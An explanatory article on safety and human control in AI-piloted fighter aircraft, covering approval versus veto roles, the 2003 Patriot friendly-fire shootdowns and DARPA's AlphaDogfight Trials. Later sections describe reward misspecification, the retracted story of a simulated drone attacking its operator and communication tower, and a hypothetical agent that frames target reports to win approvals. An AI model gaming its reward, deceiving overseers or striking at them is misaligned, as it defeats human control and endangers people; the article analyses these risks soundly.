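# Safety and human control in AI-piloted fighter aircraft

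## How a fighter aircraft is controlled, and which tasks software can take over

An AI-piloted fighter is a combat aircraft in which software does some or all of the pilot's work. Some are ordinary jets converted for experiments, with a person still aboard. Others have no cockpit, including those in the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which the US Air Force is developing to fight alongside its crewed fighters. Australia, China, Türkiye and several European countries have their own projects. The United States has fired missiles from drones since 2001, but a person on the ground decides when those drones shoot. In the newer aircraft, software may do the flying and much of the fighting, so it is less obvious who decides to use force. Engineers also have to show that such an aircraft is reliable, and diplomats have argued for years over "meaningful human control", the proposed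 standard that people must keep real, informed and accountable control over each use of force.

### Flight autonomy and mission autonomy

Aircraft have long had automatic controls. An autopilot holds a height and a heading, and in a modern fighter a computer translates the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. With flight autonomy, software also keeps the aircraft flying, follows a route and stays within the aircraft's physical limits without the pilot touching the stick. An engineer can define success at these tasks as reaching the waypoints without stalling, overstressing the wings or hitting the ground.

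Mission autonomy is the software that turns a tactical order into manoeuvres, sensor use and preparation to fire. If a commander orders an uncrewed jet to intercept two aircraft approaching from the north, the mission software has to choose which side to approach from, decide when to switch on the radar (whose emissions reveal the jet's position) and bring the jet within missile range. The flight software then operates the throttle and control surfaces, which it can do very well even on a jet with no mission autonomy.

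The second kind of software is much harder to build. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) found that it was still a significant challenge to build agents that can adapt, manoeuvre tactically and also operate weapons and sensors. The survey deals mainly with simulated opponents for pilot training, which are traditionally built by interviewing experienced pilots and turning what they know into scripted rules. This is slow and loses some of their knowledge, so researchers have increasingly used machine learning.

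Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent, the software that chooses the aircraft's actions, flies in a simulator. At each moment it receives a description of the situation, such as its own speed and height and the opponent's position, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. Its choices are mostly random at first. Over a very large number of simulated fights, training adjusts the agent to favour the actions that lead to the highest total reward over time. If only a kill earned points, an untrained agent would almost never score and would learn next to nothing, so designers add smaller rewards, for instance for getting behind the opponent. This is usually called reward shaping (Gorton and colleagues). The agent learns only from the reward, so if a designer forgets to subtract points for near collisions, it may well learn to fly dangerously close to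 other aircraft whenever that helps it win.

Machine learning usually produces a neural network, a large set of connected, adjustable numbers with no line that explains why the aircraft turns left. Inspectors can read a script of rules, but they mostly have to test a network to find out what it will do, and they cannot test every situation that might arise in a war.

### The kill chain

Air forces divide an attack into steps called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The wording goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century a force would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), "engage" and "assess" came later. Fogleman was talking about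 surface targets, but a fight between aircraft goes through the same steps faster.

In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the chain begins when a sensor detects something that might be a target (find). Sensors then focus on it to identify it and determine exactly where it is (fix), and follow it continuously (track). If they lose it, the crew must go back a step or two. Next, staff choose a weapon and the effect they want, check the target against the law, standing orders and a no-strike list, and obtain approval (target). This step can take the longest. Then someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack, and the weapon's operator carries it out (engage). Finally, sensors gather evidence on whether the attack worked and should be repeated (assess). The steps often overlap, and an armed drone that detects its own target may find and fix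 it almost at once.

A typical division of labour looks like this, though it varies between air forces and between missions:

| Step | Crewed fighter | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The pilot reads the jet's sensors; a radar plane or ground station may see the target first | A crew on the ground watches the video and radar picture that the drone transmits | Software searches the sensor data and flags a contact |
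| Fix | The pilot and outside controllers identify the contact | The ground crew identifies it, often with analysts | Software classifies the contact; a person may have to confirm |
| Track | The radar computer holds the track while the pilot watches | The drone's sensor holds the track while the crew directs it | Software holds the track and points the sensors |
| Target | The pilot or a commander selects the weapon and gets any approval needed | The ground crew or a commander does the same | Software proposes a target, a weapon and a firing position |
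| Engage | The pilot fires | The operator fires over the link | Software fires, with or without a person's consent |
| Assess | The pilot reports, and analysts study the recordings | The ground crew watches the result | Software reports, and people or software judge the result |

Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the person who operates the weapon normally has the authority to engage on a planned mission. When a target turns up unplanned, a commander may delegate that authority to whichever control post has the best information about the situation, and the pilot may need outside clearance, for example from the crew of a radar plane. The doctrine also calls for engagement orders to be "sent to, received by, and understood by" the operator of the weapon. This is simple enough with a person in the cockpit, but although software can easily be programmed to confirm that it received an order, it is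 unclear what would count as understanding one.

### Approval, veto, or neither

A person can have one of three roles when software fires a weapon. The person may have to approve each attack, which engineers often call having a human "in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the software attacks unless the person vetoes it in time. With a human "out of the loop", the person sets the area, duration and kind of target before takeoff, but neither approves nor vetoes individual attacks. An autonomous weapon system is commonly defined as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition includes systems with a human veto, because they can fire without further action from a person.

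Approval and veto can look much the same on a control screen, but they have different results when the operator does nothing, perhaps because he is busy with another aircraft, confused, or out of radio contact. The aircraft then holds its fire under an approval rule but shoots under a veto rule. Lost link, the loss of communication between an uncrewed aircraft and its operator, is therefore far more dangerous under a veto rule, unless the designers have made the software stop attacking when the link drops.

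Human approval is a limited check when software has found the target, classified it and proposed the shot, because the person approving is relying on information the software produced. That person may have an hour to check it or only two seconds, and both count as approval. Anyone assessing an aircraft therefore has to ask what happened earlier in the kill chain as well as who approved the shot.

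### Missiles that steer themselves

Fighters have carried missiles that can guide themselves after launch for more than thirty years. The AIM-120, a radar-guided missile that American fighters carry, entered service with the US Air Force in September 1991. *Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*, a page from NAVAIR, the US Navy command that develops and buys naval aircraft and their weapons, describes how it works at long range. After launch, the missile steers by inertial guidance, measuring its own motion to work out where it is, while the launching aircraft sends it updates on the target by data link. Once the target is within range of the missile's own small radar, the missile uses that radar to guide itself the rest of the way. A fuze sets off the warhead when it senses that the target is close. At shorter range, the missile can rely on its own radar, leaving the aircraft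 free to deal with other targets. The pilot can fire several missiles at several targets and turn away while the missiles home in.

No person steers the missile in the last seconds of an ordinary shot, and air forces have accepted this for decades. People who defend AI-piloted fighters can fairly point to this precedent, but it gives their case limited support, because the missile takes over only part of one step in the chain, for a short time, after a person has picked the target and fired. An uncrewed fighter with full mission autonomy could patrol for an hour, come across several aircraft that nobody had specified in advance, and choose which to attack.

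### Distance, delay and remote piloting

Pilots distinguish combat within visual range, where they fight close enough to see each other, from combat beyond visual range, where they fire missiles at aircraft they can detect only with sensors. The biggest difference between the two is how much time pilots have to decide.

Suppose a pilot on the ground is flying a jet over a link with a total delay of one second, counted from the moment the camera records the scene to the moment the jet responds. If the jet and its opponent are flying head-on at 300 metres per second each, the opponent is 600 metres closer when the jet responds than in the picture the pilot reacted to. Turning makes matters worse. At that speed, a jet in a nine-g turn swings its nose through about 17 degrees in a second and ends up some 40 metres off its old line, so cannon fire aimed using the old picture misses. A one-second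 delay is plausible, because a geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, and a signal sent through it from aircraft to pilot and back needs nearly half a second at the speed of light, before any processing by the equipment.

The same one-second delay matters much less at long range. The U.S. Air Force's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* fact sheet lists the missile's range as more than 20 miles (32 kilometres), and two jets closing at 600 metres per second take over 50 seconds to cover that distance. A remote operator could assess the situation and approve or refuse a shot in that time, but would have to act quickly. The delay is therefore a good reason to have onboard software fly and manoeuvre the aircraft, but a much weaker reason to have it decide whether to fire, at least outside a close fight. Jamming is a better reason for that, because an enemy who cuts the link removes the remote operator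 at any range.

### Friend, foe and the rules of engagement

At longer distances, a person has more time to decide but can't see the target as well. Beyond visual range, the target is a mark on a display, and a person or software has to decide what it is. The best-known aid is identification friend or foe, a system in which one aircraft sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one proves little, since the aircraft may be hostile, civilian, or friendly with a broken transponder.

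Crews therefore combine this with other evidence, such as the contact's radio and radar emissions and features of its radar echo that suggest its type. The U.S. Air Force identifies a contact at three levels: whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of aircraft it is, and, where possible, what it intends, judged for example by its course relative to friendly forces. Software can be very good at matching an echo to a type. Intent is harder to judge, because an aircraft flying straight at a base may be attacking it or may be lost.

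How much evidence is enough depends partly on the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may start or continue fighting. Commanders and political leaders write them for a particular operation and may require a senior officer's approval for attacks on certain kinds of target. The rules can be stricter than the law of war but not looser. For example, an air force might forbid its pilots to fire on anything they have not seen with their own eyes, which would remove most of the benefit of a long-range missile.

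### Three rules from the law of war

The basic rules on the conduct of attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions, according to *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States never ratified it, but the rules also exist as customary law, which binds states independently of any treaty. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) finds that state practice has established the proportionality rule as customary law.

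Distinction means that a force may direct its attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Under the treaty, if it is doubtful whether an object normally put to civilian use is helping the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The treaty gives a place of worship, a house and a school as examples, and an airliner would seem to be another. A computer that classifies targets expresses doubt as a probability. The treaty does not specify how high that probability must be before the computer may treat a contact as military, so someone has to choose the threshold.

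Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, and there is no common unit for comparing them. The treaty covers any air warfare that may affect civilians on land, including air-to-air combat over a city, where a jet that is shot down could fall on people below.

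Precautions are duties of care before and during an attack. Under the treaty, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The attack must also stop if it becomes clear that the target is not military. The pilot of a crewed fighter can watch for signs of such a mistake until the moment of firing. If an uncrewed aircraft loses its link, the operator can neither see the mistake nor call off the attack, which will continue unless the software can recognise the error itself.

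## Human supervision in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even with a working link, the people supervising a weapon may not notice its mistake in time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. Soldiers were at the controls both times. All three people aboard the jets died.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers on the ground. Its software follows rules that engineers wrote, and it classifies whatever the radar detects. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto shots. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's effort to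 find out why its crews had failed to prevent the shootdowns.

### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March it had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The findings of the British board of inquiry are in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

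The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

IFF failed on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The Tornado's transponder passed a check before the engines started, but the board concluded that it had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's crew did not know their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to use the procedures for flying home without it. The battery could send the encrypted query but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its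 way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery's crew recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The software was also at fault. Engineers had made its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles broad enough to cover the many types available around the world, and a jet descending towards its base fit them. The board wanted much narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

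Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, explains only part of this. The IFF query was hardly an independent check, because a missing reply was already one of the software's criteria for classifying something as a hostile missile. The crew had also followed their Army training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. American investigators found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

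### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted a further check before anything fired. They had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, so someone would have to switch a launcher to "ready" before it could fire.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents and the source for several details below, adds that Patriot radars could create such "ghost tracks" when they were close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director only wanted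 to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode.

The PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the seeker picked up an F/A-18 instead. The pilot was Lieutenant Nathan White, 30. The jet went down near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*.

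The official account is much less detailed. US Central Command, which ran the war, took more than 20 months to release its findings, according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004). The published summary said that two batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but it didn't explain how, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley's more detailed version gives no figure for how long the crews had to react.

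An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. The standby arrangement had added a human decision between the software and the shot, which formally gave people more control than before. But the person who made that decision believed they were only getting ready, so their approval was a weak safeguard.

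### Why the crews trusted the system

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Army could accept a high risk of error in Safeguard because a nuclear war would already have begun. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off.

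In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was very pleased with the results. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble, which he says persuaded nobody. He has a stake in his warning being right, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, and the British inquiry also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

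In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and they are slower to notice unusual events and take over than if they had been operating it themselves. They also get less practice. Before 2003 the Army's training emphasised rote drills, and its personnel system moved operators on before they had mastered the job.

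Time pressure makes all of this worse, because a crew that has lost track of the situation must first work out what is going on. But more time alone is not enough. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, had about four minutes between first seeing an Iranian airliner on radar and deciding to fire on it. Several of the crew reported that it was descending. One reconstruction in *Machine Failing* suggests that the ship's Aegis combat system had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If that is right, checking with the computer made things worse, because the crew asked about the old number and got information about the wrong aircraft.

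Patriot crews also faced far more friendly aircraft than missiles, so even a very low error rate could make many of their alarms false. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, making nearly a third of all alarms false. A crew trained for mass missile attacks would expect almost every alarm to be real.

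The sources disagree about how far crew expertise could have helped. Hawley emphasises expertise and wants operators to train on difficult cases until they know when to doubt the system. *Machine Failing* is more sceptical, because known IFF faults left operators with little time or information for overriding the software. For the Tornado, the second view seems stronger. A more suspicious crew might have waited, but almost nothing on their screens showed that the supposed missile was a jet. In the F/A-18 case, an officer who knew exactly what "ready" did in automatic mode could have avoided the shot. Neither accident can show how strong automation bias is, because no one can rerun it with a crew trained to doubt the system.

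### The case for automation

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none caused any damage or deaths. Another six missiles landed elsewhere. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that, according to Central Command, Patriot did not fire at those six because of where they were predicted to fall.

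A person can't intercept a ballistic missile manually in the time available, and operators who insisted on checking each shot could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrived at once. Hawley accepts both points and supports highly automated air defence in these situations. Failing to fire can also be deadly. In 1991, a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software caused the failure, so the case supports caution about automation as much as it supports using it.

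The friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Hawley counts two shootdowns in 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12, because it includes a US F-16 whose pilot fired on a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. The Patriot did not fire, and nobody was hurt. Two shootdowns in 41,000 coalition sorties is about one in 20,500. The rate per sortie might reassure a pilot before takeoff, but the rate per engagement is much more relevant to an operator facing an alarm.

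After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the rule nearly took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to stop, so the rule was never tested against one. The Air Force still held authority over firing when Hawley wrote in 2017.

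The Army also altered the software and displays, added oversight to firing decisions and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley nevertheless found that total training time had not increased much, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when the tests departed from their script. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure and that crews check their IFF with a controller after each takeoff. These measures would have addressed the fault that the crew of ZG710 never knew about.

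### Friendly fire since 2003

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. They made the same mistake with a second jet and fired at it too, but that missile deactivated before impact. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the ship's IFF and the network over which ships and jets share data had been malfunctioning for weeks, and that the strike group left the IFF faults largely unaddressed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat centre without knowing about the IFF problem, and that the investigators thought "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly.

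The Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser, Janes reported. The Navy also spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ship's Aegis weapon system, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). More than twenty years after the Tornado shootdown, people were again relying on identification equipment without knowing it had failed.

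Human pilots make this kind of mistake too. In March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reported that US Central Command at first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounds like a ground battery, but CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) attributes the shootdown to a Kuwaiti fighter. The Congressional Research Service lists all three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). On 4 December 2026 the US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran. The next day, Gordon's *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (2026) reported an early belief that another American fighter had shot it down, though that is not yet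 an official finding. Anyone who proposes a human pilot as the remedy for software that misidentifies aircraft has to account for cases like these.

### What carries over to an armed aircraft

The operator of an uncrewed fighter would depend on the software's picture of the air battle, as the Patriot crews did. In a long-range, head-on encounter, a remote operator might have about 50 seconds to decide, close to the minute the Patriot crew had. The operator might also be supervising several aircraft at once. If the link dropped, the aircraft would be cut off from other forces' information, much as the battery in Kuwait was.

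US missile-defence systems are a discouraging legal precedent for requiring human control. They have operated for about two decades under a demand for "positive human control", which Hawley says no one has clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met as long as someone was sitting at the console. He argues that such a weapon is fully automatic in practice if its crew is poorly trained, whatever mode it is in.

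Other parts of the Patriot case apply less well to AI-piloted aircraft. A battery under attack can't move out of the way, and there are soldiers inside it. An uncrewed aircraft can turn away or wait for better information, and if it waits too long, the air force loses an aircraft but no crew. Self-defence is therefore a weaker reason for letting it fire without approval, unless it is also protecting a crewed aircraft or people on the ground. After the Tornado was shot down, investigators could also read Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. Correcting a neural network would have required retraining it and then testing whether it still mistook a descending Tornado for a missile.

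## Learned dogfighting in simulation in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020, a software pilot beat a human pilot in all five of their simulated F-16 dogfights. These fights concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to find out whether software could learn to fight at close range. The best-documented agent in the contest had learned its tactics by reinforcement learning, unlike Patriot, whose rules engineers had written by hand.

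The contest preceded a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which was to move such software into real aircraft. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme's manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the goal was to "earn the respect of a fighter pilot". He pictured an agent doing the dogfighting while the pilot aboard supervised several aircraft, an arrangement no pilot would agree to without trusting the agent.

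### Eight teams and one human pilot

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the contest in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. They work at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which built the simulator and the practice opponents. DARPA chose eight teams, ranging from a four-person firm to Lockheed Martin, and offered no prize money. The teams' agents flew a detailed model of the F-16 in one-on-one fights. APL's simplest opponent, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. A harder one, "Bud", chose scripted responses based on the state of the fight, and the hardest had learned by fighting older copies of itself.

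The teams first met these opponents in November 2019. By the second trial, in January 2020, the leading agents were flying manoeuvres similar to the standard ones that fighter pilots learn. The final event, held online because of the pandemic, ran from 18 to 20 August. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in its semi-final and Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final.

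Heron's agent then fought a pilot with the call sign "Banger". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, the Air Force's advanced school for fighter pilots. He wore a virtual-reality headset, and both sides could use only guns. The agent usually destroyed him as the two jets first met. In the fifth fight he survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard above and below the plane of the turn, but he lost that fight too, and he never hit the agent's jet.

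### How the simulator kept score

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, give the scoring rule in their account of Lockheed Martin's entry. Each aircraft has a stock of "health" and loses when it runs out, or when the aircraft drops below 1,000 feet. If neither happens within five minutes, the fight is a draw. An aircraft loses health whenever it is between 500 and 3,000 feet from its opponent and inside a cone two degrees wide that extends from the opponent's nose. At a distance of d feet, the rate is:

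damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

This gives a damage rate of 0.8 per second at 1,000 feet (2000/2500) and 0.2 per second at 2,500 feet (500/2500). If an aircraft starts with one unit of health, an attacker who keeps it in the cone destroys it in 1.25 seconds at 1,000 feet and in five seconds at 2,500 feet. Closer than 500 feet, the rate falls to zero.

The rule rewarded an agent for getting close and aiming precisely, since the cone was only about 35 feet across at 1,000 feet and 105 feet at 3,000. But the formula ignored which way the target was facing, so a second of accurate aim from the front earned as much as a second from behind. Human pilots usually try to get behind an opponent, where they can shoot without being shot at.

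If two jets fly straight at each other and the gap closes at 1,300 feet per second, they cross the scoring zone, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in about 1.9 seconds. The average damage rate over that distance is 0.5 per second, so an agent that holds its aim throughout does about 0.96 units of damage. Each aircraft starts with one unit of health, so a single pass can nearly destroy the opponent. The opponent can do the same, so the side that gets its nose on target slightly sooner and keeps it there wins.

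Heron's agent was extremely good at head-on gun attacks. Human pilots practise under rules that discourage them. Air Force instructions tell F-16 pilots not to pass within 500 feet of each other in such training and limit the angle from which they may fire the gun. Two jets closing at 1,300 feet per second cover the last 500 feet in less than 0.4 seconds, so an air force has good reason not to want its pilots to rehearse these attacks. The agents in the contest did not have to follow these rules. Banger began by following his training and then tried to learn from the way the agent fought, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

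### Three policies and a selector

An untrained agent almost never gets its opponent into a two-degree cone, so Lockheed Martin's engineers shaped the reward. They rewarded the agent for pointing its nose towards the opponent, being behind it and closing in from there, and penalized it for being in the opponent's sights or flying too low.

They used different mixtures of these rewards to train three policies. Each policy is a neural network that turns a description of the situation into commands for the stick, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The "control zone" policy learned to stay behind the opponent, in the region where the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. Fighter pilots helped design its reward. The "aggressive shooter" earned more for hits at short range and learned to attack from any side, including head-on, even when this left it open to a counterattack. The "conservative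 shooter" earned the same for a hit at any scoring distance, so it learned to hold a firing position even if each hit did little damage. It also worked harder to avoid the opponent's distant shots.

A fourth network, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three policies should fly the aircraft. The engineers trained the three policies first, for up to a month, then froze them and trained the selector for up to a week. The selector's reward was close to the contest's scoring rule. Against any opponent, the selector won at least as often as the best of the three policies alone, and against many opponents it won much more often.

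An agent that trains against a single opponent may learn only the trick that beats that opponent, so Lockheed Martin trained its agent against thirty different opponents as well as copies of itself. The agent started with easy scripted opponents, and once it was winning more than half its fights, the engineers added harder ones, such as its own earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' agents. The training software tracked recent results and arranged more fights against the opponents that the agent found difficult.

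Pope and colleagues ran 300 test fights between the agent they later entered in the trials and three opponents: an early version of the agent and the two shooter policies flying alone. The agent won 191, lost 57 and drew 52. The conservative shooter, one of its own components, beat it in 26 of 100 fights. At the final, the agent beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, mostly by attacking from the front and side and by exploiting the pilot's mistakes.

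### Reward misspecification

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what the designers reward and what they want. Training increases the reward the agent earns, so any gap between the reward and the designers' goal affects how the agent behaves. Lockheed Martin's defeat in the final was probably an example of reward misspecification.

During training, fights often ended almost as soon as one aircraft got the other in its sights, which gave the two shooter policies few examples of shooting to learn from. The engineers therefore gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. They also left the opponent's health out of both the reward and the information the agent received. This produced more data but made training less like the contest. An aircraft with ten times the health can survive long enough to break off an attack and come round for a better one, but in the contest, with normal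 health, the first exchange often settled the fight.

In the final, Lockheed Martin's agent scored 7% more hits than Heron's, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet, while Heron's kept attacking. In a head-on pass at constant speed, the stretch from 800 feet to 500 is only 12% of the scoring zone, but under the scoring formula it contains about 23% of the available damage. Many of the fights ended with Lockheed Martin's agent destroyed and Heron's almost out of health. The engineers concluded that they had accidentally taught their agent to give up fights it had nearly won. They suspect the changes in training caused this, but did not retrain the agent to check.

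A former pilot and an Air Force officer had watched recordings of the trained policies, and the engineers had kept adjusting the rewards until the flying looked right. These reviews didn't catch the problem, perhaps because breaking off to find a better position looks like good flying. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaped rewards often encourage unintended behaviour. For their own agents they relied more on curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves step by step to the real one. This reduces the need for extra rewards, but it can't help if the final score is a poor measure of what the designers want.

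The contest's scoring counted a win with 1% of health left as highly as a win without damage, but an air force that has to pay for its jets would not. Lockheed Martin's engineers argue that their more cautious agent would be a better wingman where survival matters most. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable for an aircraft with a person aboard. A cheap uncrewed jet might be worth risking in a head-on attack to destroy an expensive enemy fighter. How much risk to accept is a military judgement, and with a learned agent someone has to make it when writing the reward, possibly years before the fight.

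### The drone that "killed its operator"

The best-known example of reward misspecification in a military aircraft is a story about an event that never happened. In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that was learning in simulation to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but its operator sometimes refused permission to attack. "So, what did it do? It killed the operator," Hamilton said, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). Hamilton said the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

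The story spread around the world within days. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes a correction that the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson said the service had run no such simulation. Hamilton still thought the outcome was plausible and said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that.

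Others were more doubtful. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he did not think it could have happened as described. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous systems, said that surprising behaviour in such agents rarely involves any higher-level understanding. Usually the agent follows its instructions too literally or finds a loophole in its reward. He gave the example of a program trained to play Tetris, in which the player loses when falling bricks pile up to the top of the screen. The program learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so it never lost.

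Scharre's point makes the details of the drone story less likely. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so the drone could have learned to attack its operator only by doing so in the simulator, probably many times, and scoring better afterwards. The designers would have had to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower in the simulator, and to give the loss of either one a realistic effect on the drone's orders.

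The mistake in the reward is much more believable. If an agent earns points for every missile site it destroys and none for obeying a refusal, it misses out on points each time the operator refuses, and training will favour any available way of avoiding refusals. Penalising one bad behaviour at a time, as the trainers in the story did, doesn't prevent the others. If designers gave points only for attacks that the operator approved, an agent that also reports what it sees could score better by describing targets in whatever way gets the most approvals. This would undermine the human check without any attack on the operator.

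### How much the wins prove

Five fights are a small sample. A pilot who could beat Heron's agent 40% of the time would still lose five in a row about 8% of the time. Lockheed Martin's 5–0 result makes luck less likely. If a human had a 40% chance in every fight against either agent, ten straight losses would happen only about 0.6% of the time. Banger also failed to score a single hit, so the agents were clearly better than very good pilots at the game they were all playing.

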